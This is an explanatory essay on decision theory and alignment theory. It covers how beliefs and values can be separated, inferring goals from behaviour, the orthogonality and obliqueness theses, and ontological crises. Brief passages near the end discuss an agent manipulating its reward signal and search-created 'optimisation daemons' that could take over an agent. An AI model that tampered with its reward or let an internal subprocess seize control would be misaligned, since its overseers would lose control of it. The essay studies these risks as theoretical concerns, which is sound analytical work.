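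Even the full preference ranking doesn't uniquely determine an agent's probabilities and values. Abram Demski illustrates this in *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* with a picture he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Each proposition is an arrow whose horizontal length is the proposition's probability P and whose height is Q = P × V, where V is the proposition's value. The slope of the arrow is therefore the value. If A and B can't both be true, the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of their arrows. Rotating all the arrows by a small angle, or skewing the whole picture, can change every probability and value without changing which arrows are steeper than others, so the ranking stays the same.

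In Demski's example, a traveller must go left or right. In L-world, the left path leads to a golden city (value 1) and the right to bandits (−1). In R-world, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right to a pleasant village (0.5). At the start, the four combinations are equally likely. Demski rotates the arrows by 30 degrees, but subtracting half of Q from each P gives simpler numbers:

| Path and world | Old probability | Old value | New probability | New value |
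|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, L-world | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Right, L-world | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Left, R-world | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right, R-world | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |

The order of the four values is the same as before. The average value of going left has risen from 0.25 to 0.29, and that of going right from −0.25 to −0.22, so the traveller still goes left. But the new credences are peculiar, because the traveller used to think the choice of path was unrelated to which world this is and now treats going left as evidence for R-world. Demski finds the same correlation after his rotation and calls it counterintuitive, but he thinks it follows from the theory.

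The new probability of each proposition is P × (1 − V/2), which is positive only if V is below 2. Other skews replace −1/2 with another number c, and all the probabilities stay positive only if 1 + cV is positive for every proposition. If the agent's values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, every c except 0 makes some probability negative, so the ranking determines the probabilities uniquely. If the values have either limit, more than one set of probabilities fits the ranking.

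Demski concludes that probability and utility are "inextricably intertwined, and meaningless in isolation". He suggests thinking of a world's probability as a measure of how much the agent cares about what happens in that world. One reader objected that the physicist E. T. Jaynes justified the laws of probability by conditions on beliefs alone, so the two concepts can be distinct even if an agent's choices don't distinguish them. Demski acknowledges that Savage's conditions rule out the rotation, though he regards this as cheating. He also concedes that it may be absurd to expect an agent to have a preference between any two events, including those it cannot influence.

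Another reader compared the rotation to a method that financial traders use every day. Suppose a boom and a recession are equally likely, but an extra dollar is worth twice as much to investors in a recession. Ignoring interest, a ticket that pays $1 in a recession will sell for about 67 cents, and one that pays $1 in a boom for about 33 cents. A trader can get these prices by valuing all dollars equally and giving the recession a probability of 2/3. Traders call these numbers risk-neutral probabilities and know that they are not forecasts. So people can use a quantity that mixes beliefs and values without confusing the two, as long as they get their forecasts from another source.

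### Telling goals from mistakes

Savage and Jeffrey both consider agents whose preferences are consistent enough to be described as maximizing expected utility, but a limited agent's choices may not be that consistent. When a beginner at chess leaves the queen where the opponent can take it, an observer who assumes ideal play must conclude that the beginner wanted to lose it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which is a rule that picks an action in every situation. All the agent's skill, biases and oversights belong to the planner. A pair (p, R) fits the agent's behaviour if

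p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy and how the environment works, so watching for longer would reveal nothing new. Any reward function still fits the policy, because there is always a planner that ignores its reward function and produces that policy. This is not very surprising, since any finite set of data fits many hypotheses. Their main result is that Occam's razor, the usual remedy, doesn't solve the problem.

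Several explanations fit the beginner's moves equally well:

- The beginner wants to win but overlooks threats.
- The beginner wants nothing and makes these moves regardless.
- The beginner wants only to make exactly these moves, and always does what is most rewarding.
- The beginner wants to avoid exactly these moves, and always does what is least rewarding.
- The beginner wants to lose, but plans as someone with the opposite goal and the same blind spots would.

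Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. A program that describes any fitting pair needs only a few more instructions to apply the planner to the reward function and output the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. Similarly, a program that describes the policy needs only a few more instructions to output the pair in which the beginner wants nothing, or either of the pairs whose rewards concern only these exact moves. These three strange explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. The last explanation, in which the beginner wants to lose, adds only a couple of minus signs to the natural one, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether the beginner wants to win or lose.

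Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the result depends on the choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann require that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs, which excludes languages contrived to favour the natural explanation.

They also conjecture that the natural explanation is more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes these prices. The natural explanation must also specify how much of each price reflects a bias, and people from different cultures, or the same person on different occasions, may judge this differently.

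The conjecture is more plausible for people than for simple machines. The shortest description of a chess program's policy may be that it searches eight moves ahead for checkmate. Even an explanation that gives the program no goal would then have to include the search, so the natural explanation is about as simple as the strange ones. An observer therefore still couldn't identify the goal by choosing the simplest explanation.

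The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. A helper's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes the helper's regret at least half the worst possible.

### Recovering a model when the goals are known

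An observer who knows the agent's goals can learn much more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good at pursuing many goals, its policy contains an accurate model of its environment. In the paper's set-up, the goal is an instruction that the observer can change, and the policy maps the history so far and the current goal to an action.

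The environment must have finitely many states, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states must not change over time, and the agent must always see which state it is in. The agent must have at least two actions and must not choose at random. Goals consist of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. The depth of a goal is its number of sub-goals. A goal may offer alternatives, any of which counts as success. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

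Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70 percent of the time. An observer tells the robot to push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt, and to choose one of two results to aim for: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. An ideal robot chooses the more likely result. The door has a 35 percent chance of opening at most six times and a 62 percent chance of opening at most seven times, so the robot switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 7. The observer can detect this switch in the robot's actions and infer that the door opens about 70 percent of the time. With 1,000 pushes, the estimate would be much more precise.

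For a transition with probability P, the theorem guarantees that the observer's estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10 percent, the error is at most about 0.1 for goals of depth 51 and about 0.01 for goals of depth 5,001. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks in proportion to δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n. An agent with a high failure rate must still contain an accurate model if it can pursue deep enough goals. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 51 is more than six times P.

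The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. To open a door at the next step, a robot has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely.

They also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the depth n of the goals the agents could pursue increased.

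This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who assume that the observer knows the environment and the policy but not the goal or the planner. Richens and colleagues assume that the observer knows the goal and the policy. They also require the agent to be competent, which rules out planners that ignore its goal or work against it.

Their set-up also assumes, much as Savage does, that success counts the same however the agent achieves it. If the robot cared twice as much about the higher target, it would switch only when the lower one was more than twice as likely, which happens at r = 8. The observer would then infer that the door opens about 80 percent of the time. At r = 7, this robot aims for a result with a 38 percent chance when the other has a 62 percent chance, so the competence requirement excludes it unless the permitted failure rate is at least 38 percent.

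The observer recovers a model of the real environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that is competent by the standards of its own model, even if that model is wrong. The same method then recovers the agent's model, but only because the observer has assumed that the agent has one. Neither version of the theorem shows that the agent uses the model to plan.

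### What restores the separation

To separate beliefs from goals, an observer needs information that the choices do not provide. For Ann and Ben, it would be enough to know either their credences or one prize that is worth the same in all weather. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 and both adopt that as their credence. Ann will take the umbrella, because it is worth 5 to her and going without is worth 4. Ben will leave it, because it is worth 3.5 to him and going without is worth 4. But the observer has to be sure that Ben has adopted the forecast. If a forecast of 0.5 leads him to a credence of 2/3, he will take the umbrella, as Ann does.

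An observer might also watch how agents choose when they can influence the events they care about. The economist Jacques Drèze developed a theory of such choices. Ann's bets on the weather don't reveal how much worse her life is when it rains, but the amount she would pay for a machine that prevents rain depends partly on this. Observing such choices helps in some cases, but it does not always identify the agent's beliefs.

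For limited agents, the observer also needs to know something about the planner. A common assumption is that the probability of a person choosing an option grows exponentially with the option's value. Mistakes are then random, so an observer can average them out. But this fails when people repeat the same mistake, because the observer will take the mistake for a goal. In principle, resource-rational analysis could supply a better model of the planner by working out which mistakes a mind with limited resources should make. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to be extremely difficult in practice. It also assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they think is certainly false.

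Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can judge one another's goals because they share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour. A spectator who sees a beginner at chess wince after losing the queen infers that the loss was a mistake. The inference is good, but it relies on the assumption that people wince at what they did not want. Someone who denied this could reconcile the wince with any of the other explanations for the loss. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will suffice to infer people's goals.

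### Separate goals inside the agent

An agent's goals can be separate from the rest of its design even if nobody can identify them from its behaviour. For example, a chess program might have one file that defines winning as checkmating the opponent and another that searches for moves likely to lead to a win. A programmer could make the program try to get checkmated by changing only the first file. Someone who saw only the original program's moves could explain them with more than one combination of beliefs and goals, but the program would still store its goal in a separate file.

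A lookup table could produce exactly the same moves as the program with no file that defines winning. To make it play for a different result, someone would have to rewrite most of its entries. Since the program and the table behave identically, behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent keeps its goals separate from its beliefs. Similarly, the trade between Ann's credences and utilities shows that Ben's credences and utilities would explain her choices equally well, but Ann may still store a probability of 0.5 in one part of her brain and her dislike of getting wet in another.

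Whether people are more like the program or the table depends on how they work inside. The AI company Conjecture's *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023) argues that human values, beliefs and ways of deciding do not exist independently of one another. Its main example is that people often dismiss evidence that threatens their political values. The usual model treats this as an error in an otherwise separate system of beliefs, but every newly discovered bias then requires another correction. Conjecture holds that people can create separate beliefs and values for a particular problem, though this takes time and effort, and the results may clash with the rest of their thinking.

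The example is weak evidence for entanglement. Someone who considers political opponents unreliable has an ordinary reason to discount their data, and an agent whose values were entirely separate from its beliefs could do the same. A better test would be to change a person's beliefs about a factual question and see whether their values also change, including values unrelated to that question. Researchers can test neural networks more directly. They have identified parts of a network that represent the state of a game board, altered them, and checked whether the network then chose moves suited to the altered board. To test for a separate goal, they would have to find a part of the network that, when altered, changed what the network pursued but not what it predicted.

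## Whether a limited agent's goals stay fixed as it thinks

The orthogonality thesis suggests that an agent could become far more intelligent and still have the goal it started with. Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that agents do not usually work this way. A chess program that keeps its goal in a separate file can search for a year without changing what counts as winning. But a person who spends a year thinking about what to do with her life may end up wanting different things, perhaps because she discovered what she had wanted all along, or perhaps because the thinking changed what she wanted.

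### Weak and strong orthogonality

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph on which more or less every point is a possible agent. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a strange goal does not make an agent less intelligent. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will happen on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man might still be very skilled at planning around his preference, which would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

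"More or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to store a complicated goal, or the processing power to act on it. An intelligent agent that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might soon make itself less intelligent. Bostrom also claims only that the combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not that anyone could easily build an agent with a goal of their choice.

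Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent agent might not want what is good. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone, learning what is good would not be enough to make the agent want it. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, the agent could have a desire strong enough to override that motivation, or it could plan very well without ever acquiring those beliefs.

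In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be more complicated or less efficient than the goal itself requires.

Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer people $1 million for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips. They would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce, and look for plans that produce many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same. It would not need curiosity to do science, because it could see that science leads to more paperclips.

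Both forms of the orthogonality thesis exclude goals that nobody could pursue effectively even if paid to, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even. Another example is making a scrambled code calculated from the universe's exact quantum state equal zero as often as possible. This exclusion covers only the difficulty of finding actions that achieve the goal. If thinking about paperclips tended to make an agent stop wanting them, that would still be a counterexample to strong orthogonality.

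Yudkowsky supports weak orthogonality by pointing to formulas for ideal agents, which leave the choice of utility function open. AIXI can pursue only functions of what it observes, such as its rewards, but weak orthogonality requires only one suitable design for each goal. These formulas need unlimited computing power. By early 2017, researchers had designs for agents that could reason about their own successors in finite time, but that time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions involved. If it were exactly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, a proposition of size 10 would take about 10³⁰⁸ steps. Yudkowsky sees no reason researchers could make such designs efficient for kind goals but not for making paperclips. Taylor replies that starting with ideal agents assumes extreme intelligence, whereas the thesis also has to cover weaker agents.

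There is also an argument that an intelligent agent would keep its goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. Bostrom likewise argues that agents have a reason to protect their final goals, since an agent will do more to achieve a goal later if it still has it. But he allows that an agent might discard part of its utility function if that part is not worth the storage it takes up, or adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it. The argument works for changes that the agent can foresee, but less clearly for changes that come from thinking, because the agent does not know its conclusions before it reaches them.

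### The claim that goals converge

The opposite view, that final goals converge as intelligence grows, comes in stronger and weaker versions, and so does orthogonality. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that Stuart Armstrong defended the claim that highly intelligent agents can have nearly any goal, but also wrote that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals, which a reader could easily take to mean that every goal is about equally likely. Convergence might be false of possible agents in general but roughly true of those likely to arise. Someone could also accept that an intelligent agent can have any goal but hold that most goals would not last, because small changes would add up until the agent had the "right" one.

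The philosopher Nick Land is the main defender of convergence in this debate. According to Taylor (2024), in *Book review xenosystems*, Land thinks that the only real purposes are those that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources, and that every final value in nature began as a means to something else. He also changes the story about Gandhi so that the pill would make Gandhi much more intelligent but might alter his values in ways he could not predict without taking it. Land thinks Gandhi should take it, because he could trust nothing more than intelligence to tell him what is right.

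One reader of Taylor's review objected that Gandhi could instead look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what it would mean to preserve his values. Taylor agreed that the pill was unrealistic and that Land was overconfident. But she thought that ordinary reflection has the same effect in practice, since it makes people smarter and changes their values. The reader answered that some people think hard about ethics and decide to keep their values.

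Even if Land is right about the pill, agents could all change their goals and still end up with different ones. Taylor rejects convergence because a perfectly coherent agent could have any of many utility functions. She sees no good reason to doubt that a nearly ideal paperclip maximiser is possible in theory, though she is much less sure that anyone could build one. She expects a paperclip maximiser and an AI devoted to human welfare to agree for perhaps millions of years about harvesting the Sun's energy and colonising the galaxy, and to disagree only about what to do with the results. Orthogonality allows this, because the two would share means while keeping different final goals.

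### The obliqueness thesis

Taylor proposed the obliqueness thesis in 2024, using a name suggested by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the researchers behind logical induction. She holds that both convergence and strong orthogonality are false. She thinks agents tend not to divide into values that are independent of intelligence and beliefs that converge as intelligence grows. On Bostrom's graph, an agent that becomes more intelligent would move along a slanted line. Its goals would change, but agents that began with different goals could still end up with different ones. Taylor guessed that the line is about 3 degrees from full convergence, though she admitted that it was unclear what question her guess answered. A reader suggested 60 degrees.

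Taylor does not claim that her arguments are mathematically rigorous. The three that depend most on limited reasoning are about inconsistent preferences, an agent's uncertainty about its own utilities, and changes in its ontology.

### Inconsistent preferences

Suppose a woman prefers a flat by the sea to one in town, a flat in town to one in the country, and a flat in the country to one by the sea. If she will pay $10 each time to swap her flat for one she prefers, a landlord can return her to her first flat after three swaps, $30 poorer. This is a money pump, which is like a Dutch book but exploits preferences rather than beliefs.

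Taylor's first argument has three premises:

1. Having perfectly consistent beliefs and preferences in a rich environment takes more computation than a limited agent has.
2. Agents with little intelligence therefore tend to have preferences that no utility function describes.
3. Highly intelligent agents tend towards consistent preferences, because otherwise others could exploit them with money pumps.

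If these premises are true, an agent's preferences are related to its intelligence. A weak agent is unlikely to have the consistent utilities of an ideal agent, and a highly intelligent agent is unlikely to have very inconsistent ones.

The results on exact calculation and planning support the first premise. The third premise is more doubtful because the woman could stop swapping flats, just as an agent with incoherent credences can refuse to bet. Bostrom notes that such an agent saves the effort of making its credences coherent.

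Even if all three premises are true, they do not show that a weak agent's goal changes. A weak chess program might rank position A above B, B above C, and C above A because it searched each pair to a different depth. With more computing power, it could remove the inconsistency without changing the file that defines winning as checkmate.

The woman has no such file. She can make her preferences consistent by reversing any one of the three, but each choice gives her a different favourite. If she comes to prefer the sea to the country, the sea ranks first. If she comes to prefer the town to the sea, the town does, and if she comes to prefer the country to the town, the country does. Thinking may lead her to one of these rankings, but nothing in her original preferences makes it the right one. An agent whose goals consist only of its preferences therefore has to change its goals to become consistent.

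This is the best version of Taylor's argument, and it makes strong orthogonality doubtful for agents like the woman. Taylor also observes that people who have thought more about the relevant issues are more likely to hold some surprising views about value, such as that most people are far too cautious in betting. This is weak evidence that thinking changes values, because people who enjoy such questions may have had unusual values to begin with.

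Taylor thinks her argument also casts doubt on weak orthogonality, because keeping very inconsistent preferences would limit how intelligent an agent could be. But a defender can say that circular preferences are not a goal, just as making the number of apples both odd and even is not. A reader asked why a limited agent should have only tractable goals, since people often want things they cannot achieve. Taylor replied that some values depend on abilities. An animal without a sufficiently complex brain will not have the values of a social animal, and one that cannot do mathematics will not care about elegant proofs. Bostrom's exception for complicated goals already allows for this.

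### Learned action values

Some artificial agents also act without storing a goal separately. The best-known example is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. This is an estimate of the total reward that will follow, with later rewards usually counting for less. After each step, the agent adjusts the number:

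new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it is now in, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The number α sets the speed of learning, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards.

Suppose a robot gives a value of 6 to taking the road to its charging station, because arriving is worth 10 and the road is open 60 percent of the time. If the value later falls to 3, the road may be open only 30 percent of the time, or arriving may be worth only 5. The value combines a goal with a prediction, so we can't tell which has changed from the number alone. A programmer who wanted the robot to pursue something else would have to change the reward and let the robot relearn every value that depended on the old one. If the robot planned with a map and a separate goal, the programmer could change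 just the goal.

While the robot is still learning, a defender of orthogonality can reasonably say that the reward is its real goal and that the learned values are only estimates of how to get it. But once learning stops, the robot acts on its table of values alone, and any mistakes in the table affect what it pursues as much as the original reward did.

Taylor suggests that the parts of the human brain that seem to contain values may similarly mix built-in values with what a person has learned about the world. This would help explain why people can change their minds about whether they are ultimately selfish or altruistic while behaving much as before.

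Learned action values make it harder to find a separate goal inside an agent, but they are not evidence against weak or strong orthogonality. If anything, Q-learning is a good example of strong orthogonality, since the same short rule works with any reward that the agent can receive often enough to learn from.

### A utility symbol inside a logical inductor

Taylor's second argument uses logical inductors. A logical inductor sets its credences in mathematical sentences the way a market sets prices. Many programs bet on the sentences, and a theorem prover gradually settles the bets. We can give the inductor something like a goal by adding a symbol U to its language, along with axioms about U. It will then have credences in sentences such as "the utility of option A is above 0.5".

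As the inductor reasons, it revises these credences, and they become more consistent. If the axioms do not determine some utilities, different inductors can also settle on different answers. Taylor concludes that the meaning the inductor gives to U neither stays fixed nor converges. She doubts that we could separate such an agent into a part that changes with reflection and a part that does not.

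Whether the goal has really changed depends on the axioms. Suppose an agent has to hand in one of two odd 100-digit numbers, and the axioms make U equal to 1 if the number it hands in is prime and 0 if it is not. At first the agent values each option at about 0.009, the proportion of such numbers that are prime. It then finds that the first number is divisible by 7 and the second is not divisible by 3, 5 or 7. It now values the first at 0 and the second at about 0.019, so it prefers the second. A slower test would show whether the second number is worth 0 or 1.

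The agent's estimates have changed several times, but it has wanted to hand in a prime throughout. All logical inductors with these axioms will eventually agree about each number, because a proof settles whether it is prime. Here, only the agent's beliefs about its utility function have changed. Bostrom makes a similar distinction for people. We want our beliefs about our goals to change as we learn more about ourselves, but sometimes we willingly change the goals themselves. For example, someone may decide to have a child, expecting to come to value the child in a way she does not yet.

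If a utility function is slow enough to evaluate, two inductors that share it could act on different guesses about its value for longer than the age of the universe. An observer might think that they had different goals. The tractability proviso covers this case because the difficulty comes from working out what achieves their shared goal.

The argument is stronger when the axioms are incomplete. Suppose they specify that gold is worth 1, lead is worth 0, and silver is worth something in between. No proof can determine silver's exact value. Each inductor's expected value for silver will settle down as it thinks, but one might settle on 0.3 and another on 0.8, depending on details such as how much weight each initially gives to the various betting programs. Given a choice between silver and an even chance of gold or lead, the first would take the gamble and the second the silver. To know what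 such an agent will finally want, we have to know both its axioms and how it forms its beliefs.

A designer can fix this example by adding an axiom about silver, but a realistic goal is harder to fix because no algorithm can find every gap in a rich set of axioms. Taylor expects that an agent that wants paperclips will eventually have to decide what counts as one, and that its answer will depend on both its starting beliefs and its later reflection. She adds that people working for Yudkowsky's aliens would also keep revising their beliefs about what the aliens will pay for. Those people would be trying to discover a rule the aliens already have, whereas an agent with a gap in its own axioms has no such rule to discover.

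A reader objected that the tractability proviso covers undecidable questions too. If the best way to pursue a goal depends on an undecidable sentence, the goal is as intractable as the sentence. This is a good reply when the goal is definite and the agent cannot find out how to achieve it, but in the silver example the goal itself is incomplete. A better defence is that an incomplete goal can be completed in many ways and some agent could pursue each one, which is enough for weak orthogonality.

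One could also try to store the missing values separately, as a set of starting credences that reflection never changes. Taylor doubts this would work, because a logical inductor also revises its credences in undecidable sentences to make them consistent with one another. She adds that MIRI researchers tried for a while, without success, to find a Bayesian interpretation of logical induction, which would have made such starting credences more plausible. Their failure is only modest evidence that none exists. The argument challenges the separation of goals from beliefs in agents with incomplete goals, which probably include people, but much less so when a designer has defined the goal completely.

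### Changes of ontology

Taylor's third argument is that an agent's goals will depend partly on how intelligent it becomes. Taylor reasons that more intelligent agents tend to adopt more accurate ontologies, that a utility function is most naturally expressed in terms of some ontology, and that nobody knows a satisfactory way to carry an old utility function into a new ontology.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects, it may no longer be clear which states of the world it should prefer. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

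He proposes a solution for simple models with a finite number of hidden states. The agent needs a map φ that assigns each new state a probability of corresponding to each old state. The utility of a new state s is then

U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the old states o. To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. To predict the result of an action in the new model, for example, the agent would translate its state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate back. A computer adjusts the maps to reduce the errors in these predictions and in what the agent would observe. De Blanc measures the errors with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

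He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, the second place with the second, and the fourth with the third. It split the middle place about equally between the old second and third places. The right end therefore still had a utility of 1 and everywhere else had 0, as intuition suggests it should.

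A small change to the goal makes the example harder. Suppose the agent had wanted to be in the third place from the left. The same map would give the fourth place in the new corridor a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. In the old corridor, the third place from the left was also one step from the right end, so there was no need to say which mattered. In the new corridor they are different places. The map gives the higher utility to the place one step from the right end, but whoever gave the agent its goal might have meant the third place from the left.

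De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. Taylor thinks the difficulty is more fundamental. In the ideal case, a new ontology agrees with the old one and adds detail, as when someone who knows the layout of a house learns what is in each cupboard. But if the house turns out to have more rooms than they thought, with different connections between them, any match between the old plan and the new one will distort something. Taylor thinks changes in physics have been more like this second case. We could choose the match that distorts least, but Taylor regards how to measure distortion as a matter of preference rather than reason.

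A critic suggested that a general procedure may exist for moving from any ontology to any other, and thought that the lack of one so far was very weak evidence that none exists. Taylor said she would change her mind if someone found a satisfactory solution. Many everyday goals survive a change of theory. People went on wanting warm houses after physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules, because they could still distinguish warm houses from cold ones under the new theory. Someone whose main goal was to please Zeus would have more trouble translating that goal into modern physics.

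An agent can avoid the problem by caring only about its own observations, as AIXI does, since these stay the same whatever the world consists of. De Blanc rejects this because designers usually care about the world itself, and the agent might manipulate its reward signal instead of improving the world. Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers it a serious possibility, though not his leading hypothesis, that only some tractable goals can remain stable in a powerful but limited agent. For example, such an agent might be able to check its own retraining properly only when its goal is a direct function of its observations. If so, strong orthogonality would be false for many goals about the outside world.

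The weak orthogonality thesis is easier to defend. One reader argued that an arbitrarily intelligent agent could in principle have any coherent utility function over an ontology that closely matches reality. Such an agent would not have to translate its goal. But real agents start with mistaken ontologies, and the corridor example shows that they may have to make a choice that their old goal does not determine. In a comment on Taylor's review, Benson-Tilsen complained that people tend either to translate the new ontology back into the old one or to give up on their old goals. He thought both responses avoid the real problem of deciding what to be.

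### Utility without complete worlds

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, questions whether a rational agent needs a utility function, fixed or changing. He criticises a view he calls "reductive utility". On this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical descriptions of the universe, its utility function gives each description a number, and a computer could calculate that number as precisely as we like. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the function has to calculate from the quarks how beautiful everything is. The agent would have to rebuild the function whenever its theory of physics changed.

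Demski also shows that some simple preferences do not fit this view. Suppose pushing a button is worth 10, whatever day the agent pushes it, and never pushing it is worth −10. We can write a complete history as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent pushes the button and a 0 on every other day. A program that calculates the utility can print 10 as soon as it finds a 1. But if every digit is 0, it will search forever, because no finite number of zeros proves that a 1 will not come later.

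His alternative is to assign credences and values directly to events, as in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, without assuming that complete worlds exist. For example, an agent might start with a credence of 0.1 that it will never push the button, 0.45 that it will push it on the first day, 0.225 on the second, and so on. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After three days without a push, the agent's credence that it will never push the button rises to about 0.47 and the expected value falls to about 0.6. After ten days, the expected value is about −9.8. The agent can calculate all of this without evaluating an infinite history. Since pushing the button at once is worth 10, the agent would not wait even a day.

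Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, in which the agent is uncertain of the utility and keeps estimating it. The agent can revise its estimates in any way that does not make it too easy to exploit. This weakens the reply that changed estimates are not changed goals. In the prime number example, we could compare each estimate with the utility function. On Demski's view there may be no function to compare them with, so there may be no clear difference between a better estimate of a goal and a new goal.

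Under Demski's approach, an agent that uses logical induction could put off pushing the button forever if waiting has some benefit, while still believing that it would eventually do so. Its beliefs would be coherent at every stage. Demski accepts that people who built such a system might strongly object to this behaviour.

A reviewer agreed that changes of ontology are a real problem but thought Demski had only hinted at a solution, because he did not specify the language in which the agent describes events or how it should revise the events' values. The reviewer pointed to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that deals with changes of ontology but keeps a utility function, defined over the computations the universe runs. One drawback is that, under this theory, an agent can never prefer that a computation not run.

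The reviewer also doubted that agents need uncomputable utility functions, and gave an example in which Demski's approach has the same problem. In the example, coin tosses determine a computer program, and the agent pushes the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. We can easily simulate any number of days. But no computer can calculate the probability that the agent ever pushes the button, because that is the probability that a random program halts. The expected value is therefore uncomputable too.

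Demski later wrote that he had set up a false dichotomy to illustrate several separate points, and that someone could hold the reductive view without requiring computability. His case shows that an agent can have coherent preferences without a fixed utility function over worlds, but it doesn't rule out agents that have one.

### Agents that a search creates

Another of Taylor's arguments could apply even when a designer has specified the goal completely. An agent with a lot of computing power might search through very many programs for good predictors or plans. One of those programs might have its own goals and use its influence to take over the agent. Researchers call such programs optimisation daemons. In a logical inductor, for example, one of the betting programs might manipulate prices to affect the outside world. Taylor takes this as evidence that simple ways of dividing an agent into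 beliefs and goals fail once the agent has enough computing power.

A reader was confident that a designer could build something like an immune system against daemons, and that an agent able to choose its own design would adopt one. Neither Taylor nor the reader has a proof. If defences take a lot of resources, and take more for some goals than for others, strong orthogonality is false. Weak orthogonality requires only one secure design that works with any goal, no matter how many resources it takes to run.
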